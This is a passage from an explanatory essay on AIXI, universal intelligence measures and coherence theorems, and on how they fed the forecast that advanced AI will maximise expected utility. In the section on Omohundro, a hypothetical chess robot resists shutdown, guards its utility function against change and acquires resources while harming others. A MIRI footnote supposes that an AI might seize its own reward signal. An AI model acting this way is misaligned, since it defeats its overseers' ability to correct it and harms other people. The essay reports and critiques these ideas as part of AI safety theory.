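- The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, when the computer U runs them on the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the observations o₁ to oₘ and the rewards r₁ to rₘ. Adding up their weights gives the prior probability of those percepts, given those actions.
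- The square bracket is the total reward from the current cycle k to the last cycle m.
- Each sum over o and r averages over the percepts that might come next in that cycle, and each "max" takes the best action available in that cycle.
- "arg max" returns the action that achieves the maximum, and AIXI takes this action as aₖ.

The actions and percepts before cycle k are the ones that actually occurred. Programs that would have printed different percepts drop out of the sum, and this is the only way AIXI learns. The remaining weights don't need to be divided by their total, because that would change every action's score by the same factor.

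The maximising and averaging steps alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. It can therefore plan to do one thing after a fall and another after a safe arrival.

### A case with two environments

Suppose the robot has two deliveries left to make and only two programs are candidates. Under both, the long way earns a reward of 0.6. The short cut earns 1 if the robot arrives on time and 0 if it falls.

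| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | Chance that the short cut succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry stairs | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wet stairs | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These programs assign probabilities to percepts, whereas the programs in Hutter's formula determine each percept exactly. The result is the same, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

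On the first delivery, the short cut has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, against 0.6 for the long way. To plan properly, the robot must also work out what it would do next in each case.

If the robot falls, Bayes's rule multiplies each program's share by the probability of a fall under that program. That gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for dry stairs and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for wet stairs. Rescaled to add up to 1, the shares are one third and two thirds. The short cut is then worth 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.43, so the robot would make its second delivery the long way. If the robot arrives safely, the share of dry stairs rises to about 0.95 and the short cut is worth about 0.86, so the robot would take it again.

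Starting with the short cut therefore has an expected total of 0.76 + 0.76 × 0.863 + 0.24 × 0.6 ≈ 1.56. The robot learns nothing about the stairs by starting with the long way, which has an expected total of 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36. So the robot takes the short cut, and switches to the long way if it falls.

If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, its best plan would be to take the short cut twice, for an expected total of 1.52. The extra 0.04 comes from being able to react to a fall, and a formula with all the maximising done before the averaging would leave it out.

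The real AIXI does this for every program and for a lifetime of any length. It is only *limit-computable*, meaning a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but no one could tell when it had settled.

Solomonoff's guarantee also becomes weaker once the agent acts. A robot that avoids stairs may never correct a false belief about them, but trying them even once may break it. Hutter explains that no acting agent can have bounds as good as those for prediction. He expects AIXI to be the best possible general agent, and gives partial support for this. He did prove that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much reward as AIXI in every environment and more in at least one.

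### An intelligence scale with AIXI at the top

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, worked with Hutter on a measure of intelligence for machines of any kind. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where π is the agent's policy, E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V is the expected total reward that the policy earns in environment μ. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

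The cap of 1 on total reward keeps the sums finite. Discounting later rewards by a constant factor per cycle is more common, but Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with a factor of 0.95 hardly plans beyond 20 cycles, and for any fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

They compare several simple agents on the scale. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after which observations scores higher than both, since it can exploit regularities in a huge number of simple environments. An agent that also plans two steps ahead does better still. In one of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide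 down. Sliding down gives 16 times the reward of resting in the same cycle, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

The weights reflect a view about what counts as intelligent. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one, handing over the note whenever the player says "yes". After a dozen rounds any intelligent player is saying "yes", but the questioner has secretly planned to shoot a player who says it in the 13th round. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, so they think a measure of intelligence should favour agents that expect simple patterns to continue, even though this sometimes harms them.

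AIXI gets the highest possible score because the score is a weighted sum of expected rewards, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises such a sum. Legg and Hutter call the connection "not coincidental", since they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Premise 2 of the argument from ideal intelligence (that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible) is therefore close to a definition, and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 1, that intelligence consists of this kind of average.

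*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts part of that premise, the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Without that principle, there is no obvious way to weight the environments in the measure. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can reverse the ranking of two agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

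### Maximisation as a starting assumption

This construction does not show that an intelligent agent has to maximise expected reward. Near the start of his original paper, Hutter observes that one can describe most known aspects of intelligence as the maximisation of some utility function, and concludes that it is enough to study goal-driven systems. He then defines utility as the sum of future rewards. In the 2003 version, he calls it "natural" to regard the agent with the highest total as the best one, and the "arg max" in the formula comes from that decision.

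Legg and Hutter chose reward as the goal because a test of general intelligence needs a way to tell the agent what to do, and they did not want to assume that every agent understands language. Reward, a number that goes up when things go well, requires much less of the agent.

Other decision rules can use the same programs and weights. A cautious robot could judge each route by its expected reward under whichever program is less favourable to that route. The short cut would then score 0.2 and the long way 0.6, so the robot would take the long way both times, for an expected total of 1.2. It does worse than AIXI on average, but its designer wanted to avoid the worst case, and average reward doesn't measure how well it does that.

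AIXI satisfies the VNM axioms, as does every agent that ranks lotteries by an expected value. This gives no reason to think that a capable agent would rank its options this way. Several researchers have tried to show from axioms that it would.

### Probabilities from contracts

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, take the rewards as given and derive the probabilities. They consider an agent that can accept or reject *contracts*. A contract lists a reward, positive or negative, for each possible outcome, and an agent that rejects it gets 0. They call the agent rational if it meets four conditions:

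1. It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. It finds a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract, with gains and losses swapped, rejectable.
3. If it accepts two contracts, it also accepts any combination of them, at any scale.
4. It accepts any contract that cannot lose, and does not accept one that is certain to lose.

They prove that such an agent acts as if it had a probability for each outcome. It accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one.

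For example, suppose a contract pays a robot 1 if the stairs are dry and costs it c if they are wet. As c rises, the robot eventually stops accepting the contract. If it stops at c = 4, its probability for dry stairs is 0.8, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. With two outcomes, we can draw every contract as a point in a plane. The acceptable contracts fill one side of a straight line through the origin, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities.

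An agent whose choices don't fit any set of probabilities must break one of the conditions. Suppose a robot accepts two contracts. One pays 1 if the stairs are dry and costs 2 if they are wet. The other pays 1 if the stairs are wet and costs 2 if they are dry. Together the contracts lose 1 whatever happens. The third condition requires the robot to accept the combination, and the fourth forbids it.

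The result depends mostly on the third condition, which is a strong assumption. A firm that would bet one parcel at certain odds must also bet a million parcels at the same odds. This is reasonable if the numbers are already utilities, measuring how much each result matters to the agent, but if they are just points that someone awards, the condition comes close to assuming that the agent cares only about the average. Sunehag and Hutter have a good argument that an agent that averages needs consistent probabilities, but a weaker argument that it should average reward.

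Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to AIXI by treating a policy as a contract. Each policy earns a total reward in each environment, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a list of rewards, one per environment. An agent that chooses rationally between such lists gives each environment a weight and picks the policy with the highest weighted sum. But there are infinitely many environments, so the four conditions also permit an agent that gives no weight to any particular environment and considers only the long-run average along the list. Sunehag and Hutter exclude such agents by also requiring that an agent's verdict on an infinite contract match its verdict on all sufficiently long finite parts of it.

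This gives AIXI's form but leaves its weights unspecified. A companion paper, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011), obtains them by adding three principles to rationality. The agent must predict by choosing a program. Its first choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and the rewards at stake. It must keep its chosen program when a new observation agrees with it.

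The principle about lengths is a form of indifference, so the probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are encoded. The paper gives the example of a closed box that contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the code first separates vegetables from fruit and then apples from oranges, indifference at each step gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code has one letter for each item, each gets 1/3. The axioms do not determine which code to use, and for AIXI the code is the programming language.

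*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2015 Sunehag and Hutter broadened their account of rationality beyond expected utility to include optimistic agents, which explore because they expect unfamiliar options to be good. Sunehag and Hutter showed that maximising expected utility can do strictly worse than such optimism.

### When preferences amount to a sum of rewards

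The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of the numerical rewards an agent receives. In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for this to be true. The outcomes in their framework are finite histories of observations and actions.

If preferences among lotteries over such histories satisfy the VNM axioms, the theorem gives every history h a utility u(h). We could then define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility. But this reward can depend on everything that happened before the step, so computing it may require a record of the whole history. Reinforcement learning researchers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

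To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery over histories that begins with t and continues with A. In terms of utilities, the axiom says that

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary from step to step. Putting the same step in front of A and B may shrink the difference between them, but cannot reverse it. The paper states the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. When γ(t) is 1, for instance, an even chance of t·A or B must be exactly as good as an even chance of t·B or A.

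The rest takes one line. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. Then

$$u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards, r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the four VNM axioms and the new one.

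Some ordinary preferences violate the new axiom. Suppose a robot can use either of two staircases, east or west, to go up and then come down. Its owner wants it to use a different staircase each way, to spread the wear, but doesn't mind which comes first. A utility of 1 for different staircases and 0 for the same one represents this preference, so it satisfies the VNM axioms. But the west stairs are the better way down if the robot went up the east stairs, and the worse way down if it went up the west. The new axiom forbids this kind of reversal, so no discounted sum of Markov rewards can express what the owner wants.

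This is a version of a case that David Abel and others had published in 2021. An easy remedy is to include in the robot's observations which stairs it went up. As with Allais's choices, whether the preference breaks the axiom depends on how we describe the outcomes.

Goals with a limit attached are harder to accommodate because they can violate the VNM axioms. Suppose a robot must make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its chance of a fall at or below 5%. Plan A makes one delivery with no risk. Plan B makes two with a 10% risk, which exceeds the limit, so the robot prefers A. If a coin toss instead decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays in the dock, B's overall risk falls to 5%, which is allowed, and its expected number of deliveries is 1, compared with 0.5 for A. The robot now prefers B, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar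 example to show why a single reward cannot always replace a limit.

AIXI does not need Markov rewards. Its reward is part of the percept, so it may depend on the whole history, and a program that simulates an environment can record which stairs the robot used. In principle, a designer with VNM preferences over histories could translate them into rewards for AIXI. But someone or something would have to watch the robot and send the rewards, and AIXI would then rank histories by the numbers it received. It would be indifferent between climbing the stairs and getting the same numbers without climbing them.

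### Utility functions in place of reward

Several researchers have therefore tried to give AIXI a utility function over whole histories instead. Averaging over every computable environment causes difficulties here that do not arise with a three-outcome lottery.

One problem is that the expected utility may not exist. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers a computable utility function with no upper limit, defined over endless sequences of percepts. A prior like Solomonoff's gives an environment with an n-bit program a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more. The largest number that an n-bit program can print grows faster than any computable function, so it exceeds 2ⁿ for infinitely many n. For each such number, some environment computes it and then produces percepts worth at least that much, whatever the agent does. Multiplying utility by probability, infinitely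 many of these environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum does not converge to a finite value.

This is true of every policy, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between them. Experience doesn't help, because infinitely many such environments fit any history. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

De Blanc lists some ways to avoid the problem. Utility could depend on something other than percepts, which would also be more natural, since people normally care about their family and not just about perceiving them. The agent could consider fewer environments. Some uncomputable utility functions also work. The simplest solution is to bound utility, and for computable functions of the kind in de Blanc's earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007),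 expected utilities converge only if utility is bounded. Hutter's AIXI avoids the problem because Hutter assumed bounded rewards and a finite lifetime.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, sets out a general version of AIXI whose utility function must be *continuous*, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference to utility. With finitely many possible actions and percepts, continuity also makes utility bounded. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function, but without continuity there may be none. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more cycle before pressing is always better, but never pressing gives a utility of 0, so no policy is best.

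Some hypotheses stop predicting because a program can run forever without printing the next percept, and no algorithm can find and remove all such programs. After a certain history, a hypothesis may therefore give one percept a probability of 0.5, another 0.3, and leave the remaining 0.2 unassigned. The original AIXI counts no further reward for the missing 0.2, but a general utility function needs a rule for how to value it.

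On the usual reading, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, or at least that its interaction with the environment ends. The designer must then assign a utility to histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that reading the missing probability as ignorance is just as natural. The 0.2 could then belong to any continuation, and they evaluate it with the *Choquet integral*, a kind of average from the theory of imprecise probabilities. In this case, the integral in effect assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

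The choice of reading can change what the agent does. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 has a one-half chance of earning 2 and a one-half chance that the environment produces nothing more. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. On the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so action 1 is better. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, because 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. This raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3, so action 2 is better. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the two readings would agree.

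Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

The death reading counts histories that break off as outcomes and assigns them the missing probability, so the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy then gives an ordinary lottery over histories, and the agent ranks these lotteries by expected utility, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require. The same is true of the ignorance reading if each broken-off history gets the utility of its worst continuation. The death reading is more general because it also lets a designer make breaking off worse than any possible continuation.

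## 2007–2017: From the theorems to a prediction about advanced AI

Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern nor Hutter predicted how real machines would behave. The theorem applies to agents whose preferences already satisfy the axioms, and Hutter assumed maximisation from the start. Such a prediction also needs a process that leads machines to behave more like expected-utility maximisers. In 2007 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was developing software that could rewrite itself, argued that self-improvement was such a process.

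### Machines that repair themselves

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that self-improving systems converge on the design of von Neumann's rational agent, whatever design they start with. A system that acts to achieve a goal has reason to improve itself, almost whatever the goal is, because better software would make all of its later actions more effective. When it examines its own design, it will find and remove weaknesses that could waste resources. Once it has removed them all, it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

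The last step needs more than the original theorem. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) conceded that it is hard to show that an AI which developed in some complicated way will obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it more convincing to show that disobeying them wastes resources. He rebuilt the theory around *vulnerabilities*, which are ways of using up space, time, matter or usable energy with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and petrol driving in circles. Omohundro claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility. The talk works through only the example of circular preferences and leaves the rest of the mathematics to his paper.

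Omohundro thought self-improvement would remove far more vulnerabilities than competition does. Evolution corrects only the mistakes that animals get the chance to make. He described a male bird that attacked its reflection in a car's bumper for hours every day for a month, taking it for a rival. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, birds that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring. A machine that can inspect its own design can also look for mistakes that nobody has exploited yet, so Omohundro expected economic theory to describe AI better than it describes people.

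The argument so far concerns only behaviour, so it concludes only that such systems can be represented as maximisers. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) went further and predicted explicit maximisers. Programmers may bury a system's goal in a complicated algorithm. If the system expects later versions of itself to make further changes, it has a reason to write the goal down clearly, because otherwise a careless change could turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. This argument is about safe self-modification and does not rely on the expected utility theorem.

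From there Omohundro (2008) derived several *drives*, defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The usual example is a robot whose utility depends only on how many games of chess it wins. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games, so it resists. If someone changes its utility function, it will stop pursuing chess, so it guards the function. More energy and computing power would help it win, so it acquires them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others in the process.

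The drives also include efficiency. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, considered two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. If an extra megabyte would speed up one program more than the other, moving memory to that program reduces the total running time. The total is therefore lowest when an extra megabyte would speed up both equally. Omohundro applied the same rule to every resource a system divides among its parts.

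These drives do not follow from expected-utility maximisation alone. A machine whose utility function ranked being switched off above everything else would also maximise expected utility, but it would not protect itself. Omohundro noted that a careful choice of utility function can counteract the drives. The prediction therefore also assumes that survival and resources will help to satisfy the utility functions of most real systems, as they do for the chess robot.

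In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accept a weak version of Omohundro's thesis, that an AI of an ordinary design could develop the drives, since every step would help it achieve its goal. They are less convinced by the strong version, that it very probably would. A system that does not yet have a utility function might judge it dangerous to adopt one, because it could permanently lose any value it failed to write down. A group of agents might agree to stay a little irrational to get along. An agent that someone could exploit in theory may also lose very little in practice, just as people buy overpriced extended warranties but few of them repeatedly lose money to the same trick.

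The point about small losses seems the most serious, because Omohundro expected a system to remove its irrationalities only where this does not take too many resources. A maximiser would prefer to avoid any loss it could, however small, but a system that is not yet a maximiser may have no reason to use many resources to prevent small losses. The process could therefore stop well short of full consistency.

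### Pizza, hospitals and fruit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known defence of the coherence argument, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He asks why anyone should expect an AI to use a formalism just because academics like it, and answers that agents which don't fit the formalism harm themselves by their own standards.

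The opening example is a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. About to get a slice of mushroom, the customer pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers free swaps from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom, and the customer accepts both. The customer now has the original slice and one penny less. Any of the six possible strict rankings of the toppings would prevent this loss, so the argument doesn't show which topping is best.

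The next example uses numbers to show what it means to avoid waste. Robert runs a hospital, has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives.

Suppose Robert pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines that the hospital could use. Buying the transplant makes sense only if a life is worth at least $1 million to him, and refusing the machines makes sense only if it is worth no more than about $33,000. No price per life fits both decisions, and he could save 29 more lives by spending the $1 million on the machines. If he couldn't save more lives by moving money, some price would fit all his decisions. For example, he might have accepted everything that costs less than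 $500,000 per life and refused everything that costs more.

Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts everything under $500,000 per life, refuses everything over $600,000 and has no options in between, any price between those two figures describes him equally well. The rule also works only for options that are small compared with the budget. A $200 million programme that saves 100,000 lives costs $2,000 per life, but he can't afford it.

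Robert might also value some lives more than others, in which case there is no single total for him to maximise. Yudkowsky replaces the lives with fruit to show that consistency still matters. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She gave four apples for each orange she got, then traded two oranges back for only two and three apples. She would have done better not to trade, whatever an orange is worth to her.

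Similar trades can make someone with inconsistent beliefs lose apples, much as the contracts on wet and dry stairs did. Someone who gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7 will value getting 0.8 apples on either result at (0.6 + 0.7) × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, and so will trade a whole apple for 0.8 of one.

Conditional probabilities need a more complicated bet. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell any number of $1 tickets at fixed prices. A ticket that pays if the stairs are wet costs 60 cents. A ticket that pays if the robot falls, with a refund if the stairs are dry, costs 70 cents. A ticket that pays only if the stairs are wet and the robot falls costs 20 cents, although the other two prices imply 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A customer who sells the bookmaker ten tickets of each of the first two kinds and buys ten of the third makes $4 if the stairs are dry and $1 if they are wet,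 whether or not the robot falls.

### Two pennies from Allais's choices

Yudkowsky uses a simplified form of Allais's problem to exploit a violation of independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning halved, so independence requires the same preference in both cases. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the $5 million gamble both times if the extra $4 million adds more than one ninth as much utility as the first $1 million, and otherwise chooses the $1 million option both times.

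A switch now controls the choice. Setting A gives a certain $1 million, and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. In one minute someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the player gets whatever the switch is set to.

Before the toss, A is a 50% chance of $1 million and B is a 45% chance of $5 million. A player with Allais's preferences pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, B becomes a 90% chance of $5 million and A becomes a certain $1 million, so the player pays another penny to move it back. The player would have saved one penny on heads and two on tails by leaving the switch alone, and so has followed a dominated strategy.

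This works only on a player who considers one payment at a time. A player who foresaw the second payment would realise that the first buys nothing and leave the switch at A. That player ends up with the gamble they liked less before the toss, but pays nothing and so avoids the dominated strategy. The pump against circular pizza preferences has a similar weakness, since a customer who foresaw all three offers could refuse the first. Whether such foresight lets a capable agent violate the axioms safely became a major question in the 2020s.

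In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. He doesn't present them as proof. He also admits that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but he replies that if a powerful machine's mistakes are too subtle for humans to notice, it will look consistent to them, and they may as well predict its behaviour on that basis. This argument supports a forecast only for machines whose remaining mistakes humans can't detect.

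### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky points to the statistician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem* for a real proof, but says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. A small case still shows how the theorem works.

Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that reads "dry" or "wet" and is right 80% of the time. The short cut has a utility of 1 if the stairs are dry and 0 if they are wet, and the long way has a utility of 0.6 in either case. The robot has four simple rules to choose from, with these average utilities:

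| Rule | If the stairs are dry | If the stairs are wet |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short cut | 1 | 0 |
| Always go the long way | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Take the short cut if the sensor reads "dry" | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Take the short cut if the sensor reads "wet" | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Doing the opposite of what the sensor recommends is worse than following it, whether or not the stairs are dry. Each of the other three rules is best for some prior probability of dry stairs. Always taking the short cut is best if that probability is above 6/7, following the sensor is best between 3/11 and 6/7, and always going the long way is best below 3/11.

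Wald's theorem generalises this. The simplest version assumes finitely many states, observations and actions, with a known utility for each action in each state and a known probability for each observation in each state. Under these assumptions, every decision rule is either the best rule for some prior over the states or dominated by such a rule.

We can see why by plotting each rule as a point, with its score for dry stairs on one axis and its score for wet stairs on the other. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between the points. An undominated rule lies on the upper-right edge of this area, where a straight line can touch the area without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the prior. We can draw nearly the same graph for Robert's hospital, with the number of children saved on one axis and the number of old people saved on the other. There the slope gives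 the relative value of the lives.

But Wald's theorem takes the utilities as given. Filling each cell of the table with one number assumes that the robot can compare any two results of a trip and that its comparisons are transitive. A robot with a preferential gap between a scratched casing and a crushed parcel could not fill in the table. The scores also average over the sensor's errors, which assumes that the robot already ranks gambles with known probabilities by expected utility. The theorem therefore gives an agent that already has a utility function a good reason to have a prior as well, but it doesn't show why an agent should have a utility function in the first place.

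John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has complained that critics of Yudkowsky's essay keep attacking the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which the essay never mentions. He thinks the theorems that matter are Wald's, Savage's and others like them. These derive an agent's probabilities instead of taking them as given, and their general lesson is that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or wastes resources.

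Wentworth is right about the essay, although Omohundro did rely on von Neumann. But changing the theorem doesn't remove the disputed assumption, because Wald takes complete and transitive preferences for granted and Savage includes them among the axioms. Wentworth also admits that the known theorems have gaps. For example, an idealised financial market wastes nothing, but in general no single utility function represents it. He thinks nobody has yet discovered the real coherence theorem, and he relies on the number of different results that support the same conclusion.

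### AIXI as the destination

The other route to the forecast treats AIXI as the limit that capable systems approach. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy's plan for a mathematical theory of agents, explains why AIXI looks like a natural limit. An intelligent agent builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to plan how to achieve its goals. It starts out ignorant and learns from observation, which suggests Bayes's rule. It needs to choose among models, which suggests a preference for simple ones and hence Solomonoff's prior. It then has to choose plans, which suggests maximising expected utility. Together these give AIXI, although Kosoy calls it a simplistic model and thinks important gaps remain.

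Omohundro's work follows both routes. In the Stanford talk, he cited a theorem that Hutter published in 2002 about a program that can solve any well-defined problem. The program runs the best method it has found so far while searching for a proof that another method is faster. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest method. Omohundro did not think the program was practical, but he used it as a framework for thinking about self-improvement. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that a system with enough power should aim to closely approximate optimal rational behaviour.

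The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much larger audience in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom describes an ideal agent that starts with a prior favouring simple worlds, updates it by Bayes's rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. This is essentially AIXI with a utility function instead of a reward. Bostrom suggests viewing AI research as a search for shortcuts that approximate this ideal with a practical amount of computation.

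Researchers at MIRI also replaced the reward with a utility function that assigns value to states of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, one of the institute's papers, assumes a future AI design with such a function, and a footnote explains why it doesn't use the reinforcement learners of the time as its model. A system that cared only about reward might seize control of its own reward signal. It might also never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. The coherence argument helped to justify assuming a utility function. *AI Alignment*, an introductory lecture by MIRI's Yudkowsky, opens with a section on why coherent decisions imply one.

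AIXI is more plausible as a limit for agents' performance than for their behaviour. On Legg and Hutter's scale, an agent could score within 0.01 of AIXI and still act completely differently from it in a group of environments whose combined weight is below 0.01. So we can't infer from a very high score what the agent would do in any particular complicated environment, which our own world presumably is.

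### Hibbard's combination

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, combined the two results in a single framework. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, Hibbard (2015) wanted a way to instruct machines that understand the world better than their owners do. Lists of rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics leave conflicts unresolved. In Hibbard's example, a police robot sees a hitman aiming at a victim, and a human may come to harm whether the robot shoots or does nothing. Hibbard gives each of nine outcomes a value between 0 and 1, with most of the weight on the victim's safety. With plausible probabilities, the expected value is 0.764 for shooting and 0.36 for doing nothing, so the robot shoots.

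The general version uses two equations in turn:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a} v(ha)$$

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, u(h) is its utility, and γ is a discount on the future. Adding an action a to h gives ha, and adding an observation o to that gives hao. The agent's model of the world gives that observation the probability ρ(o | ha). At each step the agent takes the action with the highest v(ha). If we use Solomonoff's prior for the model and the latest reward for the utility, the agent is AIXI, except that it has a discount instead of a fixed lifetime. Hibbard points out that AIXI's way of learning about the world would also work with a utility function that people choose. His book then turns to a different way of learning that assumes a finite environment. Unlike AIXI's, a computer could carry it out.

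An agent knows about outcomes only through its own actions and observations, so Hibbard treats whole histories of these as the outcomes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Each action then leads to a lottery over histories. Hibbard asks of each of the theorem's axioms whether the agent needs it to choose an action at all.

He concludes that it needs completeness and transitivity. Without completeness, an agent may be unable to decide between two actions, like a voter who knows nothing about either candidate. Without transitivity, its preferences among three actions may be circular, so that none is best. Violating continuity doesn't stop an agent from choosing. Neither does violating independence, because the histories that follow two different actions always differ in at least that action, so the two lotteries have no outcomes in common. But violating either axiom may make an agent's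 choices change in unintuitive ways as its probabilities change.

Hibbard then takes a shortcut, using the fact that any complete and transitive ranking of histories can be written as a utility function if the histories can be put in a numbered list. An agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of that function automatically satisfies continuity and independence.

However, many utility functions fit the same ranking, and they can lead to different choices, as with the delivery robot's utility for arriving late. A ranking of histories doesn't determine which function to average, or whether the agent should average at all. This matters little to Hibbard, who is advising designers and can leave the choice to them, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to predict a machine that nobody designed in this way. Completeness is also less necessary than Hibbard suggests, since an agent with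 no preference between two actions can still pick one at random.

### The case in 2026

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales traces the coherence argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky and calls it surprisingly simple. Levine makes the case in 2026 without assuming that machines redesign themselves. He argues that competition may favour agents that we can model as maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way, and that reinforcement learning builds an objective into training through its numerical reward.

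Competition is a more plausible source of consistency than a machine that searches its own code for every possible flaw. But by Omohundro's own account it achieves less, because it removes only the inconsistencies that rivals exploit, as in the example of the bird and the bumper. An AI agent that trades in a market may come to price its trades consistently and still have circular preferences about things that nobody offers to trade.

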